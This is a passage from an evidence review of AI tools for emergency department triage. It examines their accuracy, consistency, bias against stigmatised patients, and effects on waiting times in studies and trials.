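- **The four essentials**, if the tool produces probabilities.
- **Results at realistic capacity.** Sensitivity and false alarms at several shares flagged, which the researchers choose in advance to match the places available.
- **Costs.** The weights for each error, who chose them, and whether other reasonable weights would change the result.
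- **Waits.** Average and long waits by severity, from a simulation if the tool isn't yet in use.
- **A fair comparison.** Results for existing triage on the same patients, with the same information, and for groups such as older people whom triage often places too low.
- **Repeatability.** How often the tool gives the same patient the same level. When Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times each, their prompted model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on average. A version with added rules never changed its answer but was less accurate on the larger set of cases.

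The test also needs enough critical patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to include at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome. If 0.6% of visits are at level 1, as in California, finding 100 such patients would take nearly 17,000 visits. The Spanish study had nine urgent patients, eight of whom were detected. The reported 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 85% to 93%, but a standard exact calculation gives about 52% to almost 100%.

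## How well do AI models prioritise patients?

Models trained on hospital records are fairly good at ranking emergency patients by risk of becoming critically ill, and in the few direct comparisons they did better than existing triage. Language models are less reliable. They can usually pick the more urgent of two patients whose triage levels are far apart, but when they read a triage conversation, they match the correct level much less closely than clinicians do. Adding a single detail can also change which patient they put first.

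### Models trained on hospital records

Researchers build these models by giving software the records of thousands of past visits. Each record includes what staff knew when the patient arrived, such as age, vital signs and main complaint, and what happened later, such as admission to intensive care. The software learns which combinations tended to come before a bad outcome, then estimates how likely one is for a new patient. Other models learn to predict the triage level a nurse would assign. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes one of these, KATE, which predicts the five ESI levels from both the structured fields and the text of the record.

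Ashour and El-Banna's October 2026 review found a pooled AUC of 0.874 for critical illness or deterioration in adults. The 95% confidence interval, 0.845 to 0.898, is for the average across the four studies. The prediction interval is more relevant to a hospital considering such a model, because it shows where the result of a new study would probably fall. It is wider, from 0.803 to 0.922, because the four studies differed a great deal. Its lower end is slightly below the ESI's own AUC of 0.82, which Nguyen found for adults under 65 at one American hospital, though this comparison is rough because the hospitals and outcomes differ.

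Comparisons within a single study are more informative. The review found four, and the AI-assisted model had the higher AUC in all of them, by 0.065, 0.097, 0.108 and 0.120. If a model's AUC is 0.1 higher, then out of every 100 pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, it ranks the patient who had the outcome first in ten more. Ashour and El-Banna couldn't combine the four differences because the studies didn't report how uncertain each one was.

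Models that predicted admission or disposition had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.93. Two studies of children reported AUCs of 0.85 and 0.99, but two results that far apart are not enough to support a general estimate.

Many of the models had not been tested at a second hospital. A model may learn patterns specific to the hospital where it was trained, such as which patients doctors there tend to send to intensive care, and be less accurate elsewhere. Many studies also included little information about calibration. Ashour and El-Banna also write that a high AUC doesn't show that a model improves patient outcomes or is ready for use.

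In their review, the researchers also estimate that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures come from scenario modelling, not counts of real patients. The researchers assumed how common critical illness is and where staff set the cut-off, then calculated the results. If these assumptions held, a department would have about one to ten extra false alarms for each extra critically ill patient it caught, which would be a good trade-off by most of the thresholds discussed earlier.

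Language models may cope better than conventional machine learning when a hospital's data differ from the training data. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on emergency triage and found that language models were more robust when the mix of patients changed or information was missing, both of which happen constantly at a triage desk.

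### Choosing between two patients

The best-known early test of how well a language model prioritises patients dates from May 2024. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes how Christopher Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, tested GPT-4 using records of 251,000 adult emergency visits. They gave the model the histories of two patients at a time and asked which one was more urgent. An answer was correct if it matched the patient the nurse had assigned the more urgent ESI level. GPT-4 was right in 89% of pairs, and Healthcare Dive reports that this was comparable to the performance of a physician who judged a subset of them.

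The test was easier than the university's announcement suggests when it calls AI "as good as a physician" at prioritising patients. *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (Solomon, 2024) reports that the researchers used 10,000 pairs of patients, balanced across the ten possible combinations of two different urgency levels. Only four of those combinations are neighbouring levels, such as 2 and 3. The other six are at least two levels apart, including one that pairs level 1 with level 5.

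In real waiting rooms, far more pairs of patients are close in urgency. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the triage levels of 180,057 patients at a Boston hospital, 88% of whom were at level 2 or 3. Two patients drawn at random from the full group have the same level 42% of the time. When their levels differ, they are one level apart in 83% of cases.

If GPT-4 made all its mistakes on pairs of patients at neighbouring levels, it would have been correct on 72.5% of those pairs and on all the others. With the Boston mix of patients, its accuracy on pairs with different levels would then fall from 89% to about 77%. This is the most pessimistic split of the errors, so the true figure is probably between the two. The test also left out pairs at the same level, where help would be most useful because the level the nurse assigned doesn't determine who goes first.

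A second problem is when the notes were written. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Lee, Shang and colleagues, objects that a two-patient comparison of this kind relied on notes that staff wrote after triage. Williams and colleagues therefore showed that a 2023 model could recognise large differences in urgency from a doctor's account of the patient, which was an achievement at the time, but they didn't show that it could do a triage nurse's job.

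### Reading a triage conversation

Triage nurses hear a patient's complaint, then ask questions and take measurements until they know enough to choose an urgency level. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, the September 2026 study of simulated conversations, tested whether six language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could follow that process.

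The researchers tested each model on complete records and on conversations split into five instalments. In a third test, the model could decide after each instalment whether to assign an urgency level or wait for the next instalment. Three clinicians also took the third test, on 50 of the conversations.

The scores are quadratic weighted kappas.

| | Complete record (425 cases) | Whole conversation (425 cases) | Level chosen when ready (50 cases) |
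|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.347 | 0.016 |
| Three clinicians | – | – | 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 |

The study's abstract contrasts the clinicians with a best model score of 0.295. That score comes only from the third test, which used 50 conversations written by another language model, and it makes the models look worse than the other results do. Most models assigned a level a quarter or half of the way through a conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. Stopping early can't fully explain the low score, because the models scored between 0.31 and 0.50 when the researchers made them answer at those same points on all 425 conversations.

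The models also did better on 50 conversations written by two experienced emergency clinicians, with scores between 0.48 and 0.63 after the whole conversation. Those estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.83 for the best one.

Even so, the gap between models and clinicians is large, although the clinicians had little emergency experience. The nurse had worked in emergency care for a year, one doctor for two years and the other for three months. Their agreement with the correct levels is higher than nurses usually reach with each other on real patients. This may be because software wrote each conversation from a case with a known level and made the clues unusually plain, but the models had the same clues.

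The researchers then tested which parts of a conversation the models were using. Agreement usually fell when they deleted the opening four turns, in which the patient says what is wrong, but hardly changed when they deleted later turns. They call this anchoring on the chief complaint, though the order of the turns wasn't the main problem. When they moved the complaint to the end, agreement returned to about its usual level once the model had read it. The models relied on the complaint wherever it appeared and made little use of anything else.

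Setting a patient's urgency level from the first complaint alone is dangerous when that complaint is ordinary and the warning signs emerge later. For example, a woman who says she has a stomach ache may mention only when asked that she has missed a period and fainted that morning. A model that sets her level from "stomach ache" would leave her in the waiting room.

The models did detect such details. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs in the later part of each simulated conversation, the two lists shared an average of 3.8 signs for patients at level 1 and 1.8 for those at level 5. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversations went on. By the end, it was typically about a sixth to a half of what it had been after the complaint.

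All six models tended to choose levels 2 and 3, and all undertriaged level 1 patients at every stage, as did the model that Heerschap and colleagues tested. Letting the models reason at length before answering didn't reliably help. Taking a vote among them is unlikely to help much either, because they agreed with each other more than with the correct answer.

In this study, the models were given questions that someone else had asked. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark (August 2026) tests whether a model can generate good questions itself. They built simulated triage interviews from 4,041 real emergency visits and divided each visit's record into three parts. The model playing the nurse receives what staff knew at the start. The model playing the patient receives the symptoms, medicines and history that a patient could report, and discloses them in conversation. Neither model receives the third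 part, which covers what happened after triage. A third program checks every answer against the record and notes when each fact first came up.

In one test, different models play the nurse while the simulated patient stays the same. A separate model then reads the conversation and assigns a level, so the researchers can see whether the nurse model's questions made that level more accurate. In a second test, every model reads the same finished conversation, predicts the level the real nurse recorded and explains it to the patient. Zhu and colleagues found that models that did well on one test didn't consistently do well on the other. A hospital would therefore need to test both abilities before letting a model interview patients.

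In this design, the simulated patient can report only what somebody wrote down, so a model gets no credit for a good question that the original nurse never asked.

### Circular preferences

One way to rank a whole waiting room with a language model is to ask it to compare two patients at a time, then combine the answers. This keeps each decision simple, but the answers may contradict each other. In a hypothetical example, a model puts a man with chest pain ahead of a woman with asthma because of the risk to his heart. It puts the woman ahead of a confused elderly man because she is breathing faster, and the confused man ahead of the man with chest pain because confusion is a danger sign. No ranking of the three patients is consistent with all three choices.

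Pokharel and colleagues measured how often this happens using a coefficient of consistency that Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

consistency = 1 − (circular trios / largest possible number of circular trios)

A fourth patient has a sprained ankle, and the model correctly puts them behind the other three. Four patients make four trios, of which at most two can be circular at once. Here one is circular, so the consistency is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A model with no circular trios scores 1.

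A ranking should also stay much the same when the process is repeated. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of patients in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If two rankings of four patients differ only in the order of two adjacent patients, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

The researchers tested three small open models on 500 of the Boston patients. Each model compared a random 40% of all possible pairs, and they then repeated this with a new random selection. The share of circular trios below follows from the researchers' coefficients.

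| Model | Consistency | Circular trios | Tau between two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.900 | 2.5% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.839 | 4.0% | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.819 | 4.5% | 0.897 |

Choosing at random between the patients in each pair would make 25% of trios circular, so all three models did much better than chance. But ten waiting patients make 120 trios, and at these rates three to five of them would be circular. The order of the patients in those trios then depends partly on the method used to combine the answers. Pokharel and colleagues consider this unfair in itself, because a patient could wait longer for no medical reason.

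They stress that no model was best on both measures. Llama was the most consistent and Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings, both for these patients and in three sets of records of people seeking housing. For the emergency patients, however, the three values of tau differ by less than 0.003, which is too little to matter, so Llama is the best choice of the three on these figures. The trade-off is clearer in the records of homeless families, where Qwen had a higher tau than Llama (0.930 against 0.880) but lower consistency (0.793 against 0.867).

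A tau of 0.90 means that about one pair in 20 changed order between the two rankings. Some of these changes come from the random choice of pairs, so more comparisons would reduce them. More comparisons wouldn't reduce the share of circular trios, which reflects the quality of the model's answers. A hospital could estimate that share before using a model by having it compare every pair among 30 past patients, which takes only 435 comparisons.

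Neither measure says whether the ranking is right. A program that always put patients in alphabetical order would score a perfect 1 on both.

These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems. They sometimes named one patient as more urgent and then gave reasons for choosing the other, so the researchers needed another model to determine which patient each answer favoured. Pokharel and colleagues note that weaker models tend to give more circular answers in other tasks, so the leading models would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published the same test of them on emergency patients. If a model scores each patient separately and staff rank patients by score, the ranking cannot be circular, though the scores may still be wrong.

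### Details that lower a patient's priority

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas also compared patients two at a time, but they judged the answers by what later happened to the patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to pair patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open language models which patient was more likely to get worse and which should go first.

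Given only neutral clinical information, all three models chose correctly well over half the time, picking the patient who later deteriorated. This is good evidence in the models' favour, because existing triage usually puts such patients at the same level and a model that can tell them apart adds information.

The researchers then added one detail to a patient's summary and asked again. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who would deteriorate as a frequent user of the emergency department turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-user label did harm in every model and at both hospitals, but the size of the effects varied a lot between models.

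Wording mattered as well. The stigmatising version of a detail did more harm than the neutral version in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. UT Southwestern gives two examples:

| Neutral | Stigmatising |
|---|---|
| "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" | "17 visits in the past 12 months" |
| "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" | "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" |

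These pairs differ in medical facts as well as tone. Injecting heroin today and being in stable treatment are different medical situations, so part of the effect could be a response to that difference. But the direction of the change is then harder to defend, because recent injecting brings a risk of overdose and serious infection and should, if anything, raise a patient's priority.

According to Alexander, the researchers added the detail to the description of the patient who went on to deteriorate. Any detail that lowered priority would therefore look harmful, even if it correctly indicated a lower risk. To test whether frequent visits indicate a lower risk, researchers would have to check whether frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs and complaint. Triage staff are known to take frequent visitors less seriously, and the models may have learned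 to do the same from what people write about these patients.

Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change. Findings on demographic bias differ between other studies. Lee, Shang and colleagues report pervasive bias across combinations of sex and race. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* cites a 2025 study in which language models gave marginalised groups a higher priority than others with the same clinical details. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect patient details, each in a positive and a negative version, and found that these details led models to discriminate. The studies used different models, patients and definitions of bias, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patients' outcomes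 before use, and the variation between models is a good reason to do so.

### Advice to people at home

Much of the testing of leading models concerns advice on where and when to seek care, which is a different task from ordering a queue. The broadest of these tests, *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), combines 914 cases from five earlier datasets, including online forum posts and written medical cases. Each case has one or more of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Twenty emergency physicians labelled most of the cases, with five judging each one.

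The researchers tested 12 models on the 527 cases with a single clear answer. They asked each model first to choose one of the four options and then to reply as it would to an ordinary user. They used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate how urgent the advice in the replies was.

| Model | Correct when choosing an option | Not urgent enough | Correct in conversation | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
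| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

All 12 models gave advice that was not urgent enough more often in conversation than when choosing an option. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at choosing an option, yet a quarter of its conversational replies were not urgent enough. GPT-4.1 may have misjudged some of those replies, as its judgements matched those of human readers 75% to 84% of the time. But the human readers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the replies must often have been vague about urgency.

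Half of the 527 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to an emergency department would be 50% accurate and never understate a case's urgency. Linzmayer and colleagues also kept 217 cases on which the physicians disagreed. The models' answers varied less than the physicians', so a model's answer may sound certain when doctors would disagree.

These results are only weak evidence of how well AI models can decide who should be seen first in an emergency department. Most people at level 1 or 2, and many at level 3, would get the same advice to go there now, and the benchmark doesn't rank them against each other.

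Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, on 60 cases they wrote, each presented in 16 versions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reported that the system's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

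Ramaswamy told Digital Health Insights that the system did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions but struggled when the danger was less obvious. It also advised seeing a doctor in about 65% of the cases where home care would have been enough. The study's 960 responses came from only 60 different cases, so the 52% is based on far fewer separate emergencies than responses.

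Other chatbots did much better on psychiatric emergencies. *One-shot emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 written cases. The chatbots almost never missed an emergency, but often treated milder cases as more urgent than they were. They may have done better because a person who writes about suicide usually makes the danger explicit, whereas someone with early ketoacidosis may mention only thirst and tiredness. Differences between the products could also explain the results, and only testing the same systems on both sets of cases would separate the two explanations.

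### Diagnosis and priority on the same cases

At least one study, *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (2023), scored the same model on both diagnosis and triage. GPT-4 gave a diagnosis and a triage level for each of 45 written cases, and reviewers marked both answers. The triage levels were emergency, non-emergency and self-care, so the study tested advice on where to seek care. It couldn't show whether the model would rank two emergency patients correctly.

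Two of the studies above offer more recent but indirect evidence that a model can recognise a danger without giving it the right priority. In the simulated conversations, Claude and GPT-5.5 could list a patient's warning signs and still assign the wrong level. Digital Health Insights reports a case from the ChatGPT Health test in which the system appeared to understand the risk but didn't make its advice more urgent. Neither study scored the models' diagnoses, so they can't show how often a model that correctly identifies the illness still assigns the wrong priority.

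A direct test would give a model only the information available on arrival, ask for both a differential diagnosis and a priority level, and report the two results together for each patient. Separate averages don't show how often a model gets the diagnosis right but the priority level wrong. If it names the right diagnosis for 80% of patients and the right level for 70%, this could happen for anywhere from 10% to 30% of patients.

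## Does AI prioritisation change waits and outcomes?

Patients' stays in three American emergency departments became shorter after nurses started using an AI triage tool, and a simulation suggests that reordering CT scans would deliver important results sooner. Nobody has shown convincingly that AI prioritisation prevents deaths or lasting harm among emergency patients. In a large randomised trial outside emergency care, AI prioritisation sped up one step but did not change the time to diagnosis.

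A triage score can affect a patient's health only through several steps. The software turns the score into advice, a nurse accepts or rejects it, the patient waits for a shorter or longer time, treatment starts sooner or later, and this may or may not change the outcome. In an invented example, ordinary triage would give 100 critically ill patients too low an urgency level. A tool recommends a higher level for 60 of them, and nurses accept the advice for 45. A doctor is free to see 30 of those sooner, treatment starts earlier for 20, and the earlier start saves 2 lives. A more accurate model would directly raise only the number of patients for whom the tool recommends a higher level, which is 60 here.

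### AI advice for triage nurses

The fullest evidence from real triage desks comes from Taylor, Chmura, Hinson and colleagues, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025). They introduced a tool at three emergency departments in one health system in the northeastern United States and compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at each department. The departments started using the tool on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023, and recorded 174,648 visits in the two periods combined. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues used the same visits for an economic analysis, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026).

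The tool uses conventional machine learning, not a language model. From the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems, it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

- death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- surgery within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital.

If the probability of either of the first two is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For other patients, the probability of admission guides the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation of how the patient's details led to it. The nurse records whether they agree with it, then assigns a level, which can differ from the tool's.

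The levels nurses assigned changed considerably. In this table, the figures for levels 1 and 2 are the totals that Levin and colleagues give minus the other levels.

| Priority level | Visits before the tool | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

Nurses also became better at recognising patients who went on to need critical care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article on the study. The share of patients they put at the top two levels fell, so the improvement did not come from using those levels more often. If the patients were similar in both periods, the nurses were ranking them more accurately.

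The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Jikguard reports the largest improvements among the sickest patients, whose time before transfer to critical care fell by more than two hours. That time also depends on whether intensive care has a free bed, so the tool is unlikely to explain all of the reduction.

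Part of the overall gain probably came from directing patients to different areas. Levin and colleagues explain that patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area or one where they don't need a bed, while those at level 3 tend to wait longer. Moving a patient from level 3 to level 4 can therefore shorten their stay, even though it ranks them as less urgent.

It is harder to tell how much the advice itself helped. Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally identified high-risk patients better than the tool did alone, and nurses who seldom agreed did worse than the tool. Following the advice may have improved the first group's decisions, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those nurses may have been better at triage, and so better at judging when the tool was right. A skilled nurse would often reach the same answer as an accurate tool without seeing it.

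### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

Taylor and colleagues tested the tool in ordinary care, with nurses free to ignore it, so their results reflect how nurses responded to it, which studies of stored records leave out. A before-and-after comparison can show that triage and waiting times changed when the tool arrived, but not what would have happened over the same months without it.

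The 180 days before each department introduced the tool and the 180 days after fall in opposite halves of the year. If a department introduces the tool in spring, the "before" period includes winter, when respiratory infections fill hospitals, and the "after" period includes summer. Staggering the start dates reduces this problem, because one bad winter would not distort all three comparisons in the same way. But three departments are too few for such differences to cancel out reliably, and the study ran through the pandemic.

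A change in the mix of patients can also make stays look shorter. Suppose 50 patients stay for 120 minutes and 50 for 480, an average of 300 minutes. If ten more patients with minor problems stay for 120 minutes each, the average falls to 284, though nobody has moved through the department any faster. At the three departments, the number of patients who stayed until staff decided where they should go next rose by 9.6%. The researchers adjusted only for differences they had recorded.

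Levin and colleagues treat the extra visits as a benefit of the tool, reasoning that shorter stays made room for more patients. Demand could also have risen for other reasons, such as people returning to hospitals after the pandemic. They calculate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same, but acknowledge that both figures would be wrong to the extent that something else caused the changes. The employers listed on their paper include Danaher, a diagnostics company.

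The study by Taylor and colleagues followed patients only until they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether recognising more critically ill patients at triage led to fewer deaths.

### Randomised trials and later use

Randomly choosing when or for whom staff use a tool would control for seasons and most other hidden differences between the groups compared. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes 18,000 adults at a hospital in Istanbul, allocated equally to three triage methods. One was Infermedica, an AI tool that assesses symptoms. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica, 25 with the Emergency Severity Index and 35 with the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester.

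The paper is too inconsistent to support these results, which would be remarkable if true. Boğa also sorted patients into three risk groups by their condition on arrival. The highest-risk group contained 20.0% of the Manchester patients and 9.9% of the Infermedica patients. Randomly allocating 6,000 people to each method would almost never produce a gap that large. If the Manchester patients were sicker, the comparison of deaths is unfair. If the risk groups instead reflect the triage method, they aren't evidence that the patients were comparable.

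The study's ethics approval, dated seven months after the last patient, is for analysing routine records, which is hard to reconcile with assigning patients to different methods. Boğa calls the study observational and says it can't establish causality. The study also excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those who needed immediate life-saving treatment, the group for whom triage matters most.

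Comparing individual patients in the same waiting room is difficult even in a well-run trial, because they compete for the same doctors. If a tool shortens its patients' waits by 10 minutes on average and lengthens those of an equally large comparison group by 10, the groups differ by 20 minutes but the overall average wait is unchanged. Comparing whole days with the tool on to whole days with it off avoids most of this problem.

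Reviews disagree about whether earlier randomised trials exist. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covers six studies and describes their designs as observational, cross-sectional or system development. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, a review of reviews, cites another review that counts five randomised trials among seven studies of emergency triage. The two sets of studies probably overlap, because they come from almost the same countries and the smallest study in each has 146 patients. If so, at least one review may have mislabelled some designs.

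Hospitals have adopted AI triage without waiting for trials. By the summer of 2025, nine emergency departments in Shanghai were using the same system, which takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's main complaint and recommends one of four triage levels. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses there who had used the system for at least three months. It measured their willingness to use the system, which affects how often they follow its recommendations, but the survey can't show whether patients waited less.

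### A faster report without a faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial gives much stronger evidence of what reordering a queue can achieve, though its patients were not emergencies. General practitioners and other primary care staff had referred them for chest X-rays, which can reveal lung cancer. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays taken at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024.

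The researchers randomly chose the weekdays on which each trust would use prioritisation. On those days, the software sent an alert for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so staff could report on it first. The software analysed every X-ray on all days, and staff could always see its findings when writing a report. The trial therefore tested the effect of changing the reporting order, not whether AI helps people read X-rays.

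| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, if done within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis also did not differ significantly. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation, counting all CT scans, including many unrelated to the X-ray.

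The trial included 558 people with lung cancer, enough to rule out a large improvement but not a saving of a few days. Its confidence interval for the time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer with prioritisation.

The reports arrived about 13 hours sooner, but the median time to diagnosis without prioritisation was 46 days. Even if diagnosis had also come 13 hours sooner, that time would have fallen by only about 1%.

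A faster first step can also leave the total wait unchanged. Suppose a CT scanner takes ten patients a day and is fully booked for the next eight days. If all the X-ray reports arrive half a day earlier, patients join the scanner's waiting list half a day earlier, but the scanner still takes ten a day in the same order. Each patient waits half a day less for the report and half a day more for the scan, so they are scanned when they would have been anyway.

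Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, gave a similar explanation in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran the trial: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Patients in the trial had 2,766 scans within 14 days, but only 477 were within 72 hours.

An earlier trial by members of the same team changed more of the process. Radiographers reported on the X-ray immediately, and patients who needed a CT scan could have it the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that faster reports can help if staff are ready to act on them. Woznitza and colleagues recommend against prioritising X-rays with AI in this setting, and suggest that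 hospitals may need to do further tests immediately after a finding is confirmed.

The software may be more useful as a second opinion than for reordering the reporting list, which doesn't help patients whose X-rays are then reported as normal. It flagged an abnormality in 53 patients with lung cancer whose X-rays the human reader had reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the reader and the software found an abnormality.

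Despite the trial's result, prioritisation could still work in an emergency department. Thirteen hours is a tiny part of the time needed to diagnose lung cancer, but it is longer than the period in which doctors can usually give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Bottlenecks are a problem in emergency departments too, however. If a tool identifies a critically ill patient in seconds but every treatment room is full, the patient may still wait until staff can free a room.

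### Reordering emergency CT scans

Researchers at Stanford University simulated prioritisation at a later stage of emergency care, when patients are waiting for a CT scan that a doctor has ordered. DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* reports that they trained a model on data from nearly 314,000 emergency visits between August 2020 and August 2024. The model estimates the probability that a scan will be "actionable", meaning that it will show something clinicians need to act on. They then simulated the queue for almost 21,000 other scans, once in order of request and once in the order the model recommended.

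| | Actionable scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Change in median wait | 10.75 minutes shorter | 5.8 minutes shorter |
| Change in 90th percentile wait | 43.36 minutes shorter | 14.46 minutes longer |

The share of actionable results available within an hour rose from 48% to 57%. The median wait fell for both groups, even though reordering scans of equal length only redistributes the waiting. This was possible because some patients with non-actionable scans waited much longer, and a median doesn't reflect how long the longest waits are.

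The model achieved 80% to 87% of the benefit that perfect predictions would have given. A perfect model would therefore increase the benefit by only about 15% to 25%. To improve further than that, the department would need more scanner time or a different process.

A model that predicts only whether a scan is actionable could rank a growth that needs follow-up next month as highly as a bleed that needs surgery within the hour. The simulation also ends when the result is available, so it doesn't show whether doctors would read the result promptly or start treatment sooner. Nobody has yet tested the model in a working department.

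AuntMinnie's *AI-assisted tool cuts CTPA report turnaround, exam wait times* (2023) reports that a team at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center tested AI reordering on actual scans and found that it cut the wait for a radiologist to read those showing a clot in the lungs by about 12 minutes. The benefits it describes are faster reports, which do not show that patients were treated sooner.

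### Predicting how much time a tool will save

Before buying a tool that flags medical images, a hospital can estimate its effect on waits. FDA researchers developed a method for this, available as software called QuCAD. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method combines the tool's sensitivity and specificity with facts about the hospital: how often scans arrive, how common the target condition is, how many radiologists are working, how long they take to read a scan, and what share of scans they already read immediately at a doctor's request.

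The method then uses the theory of priority queues to calculate average waits with and without the tool. It assumes that a radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and returns to the unflagged scan later. The following example uses invented figures for one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan on average. One scan in ten shows the target condition, no scans are already emergencies, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

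| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Average wait without the tool | With the tool: patients with the target condition | With the tool: patients it doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 6 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 13 minutes | 109 minutes |

The same tool saves patients with the target condition 8 minutes in the quietest department and 77 in the busiest. This agrees with Thompson and colleagues, who found that such tools help most in busy, short-staffed settings. A hospital needs to know more than a tool's sensitivity and specificity to predict how much time the tool will save.

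Thompson and colleagues note that some radiologists may prefer to finish the scan they are reading before opening one the tool has flagged. In the department that is busy 80% of the time, this would reduce the time saved for patients with the target condition from 34 to 27 minutes. Scans that doctors have already marked as emergencies gain nothing, since radiologists read them first with or without the tool. An emergency department that marks most of its dangerous cases this way therefore has less to gain, even if it sees many of them.

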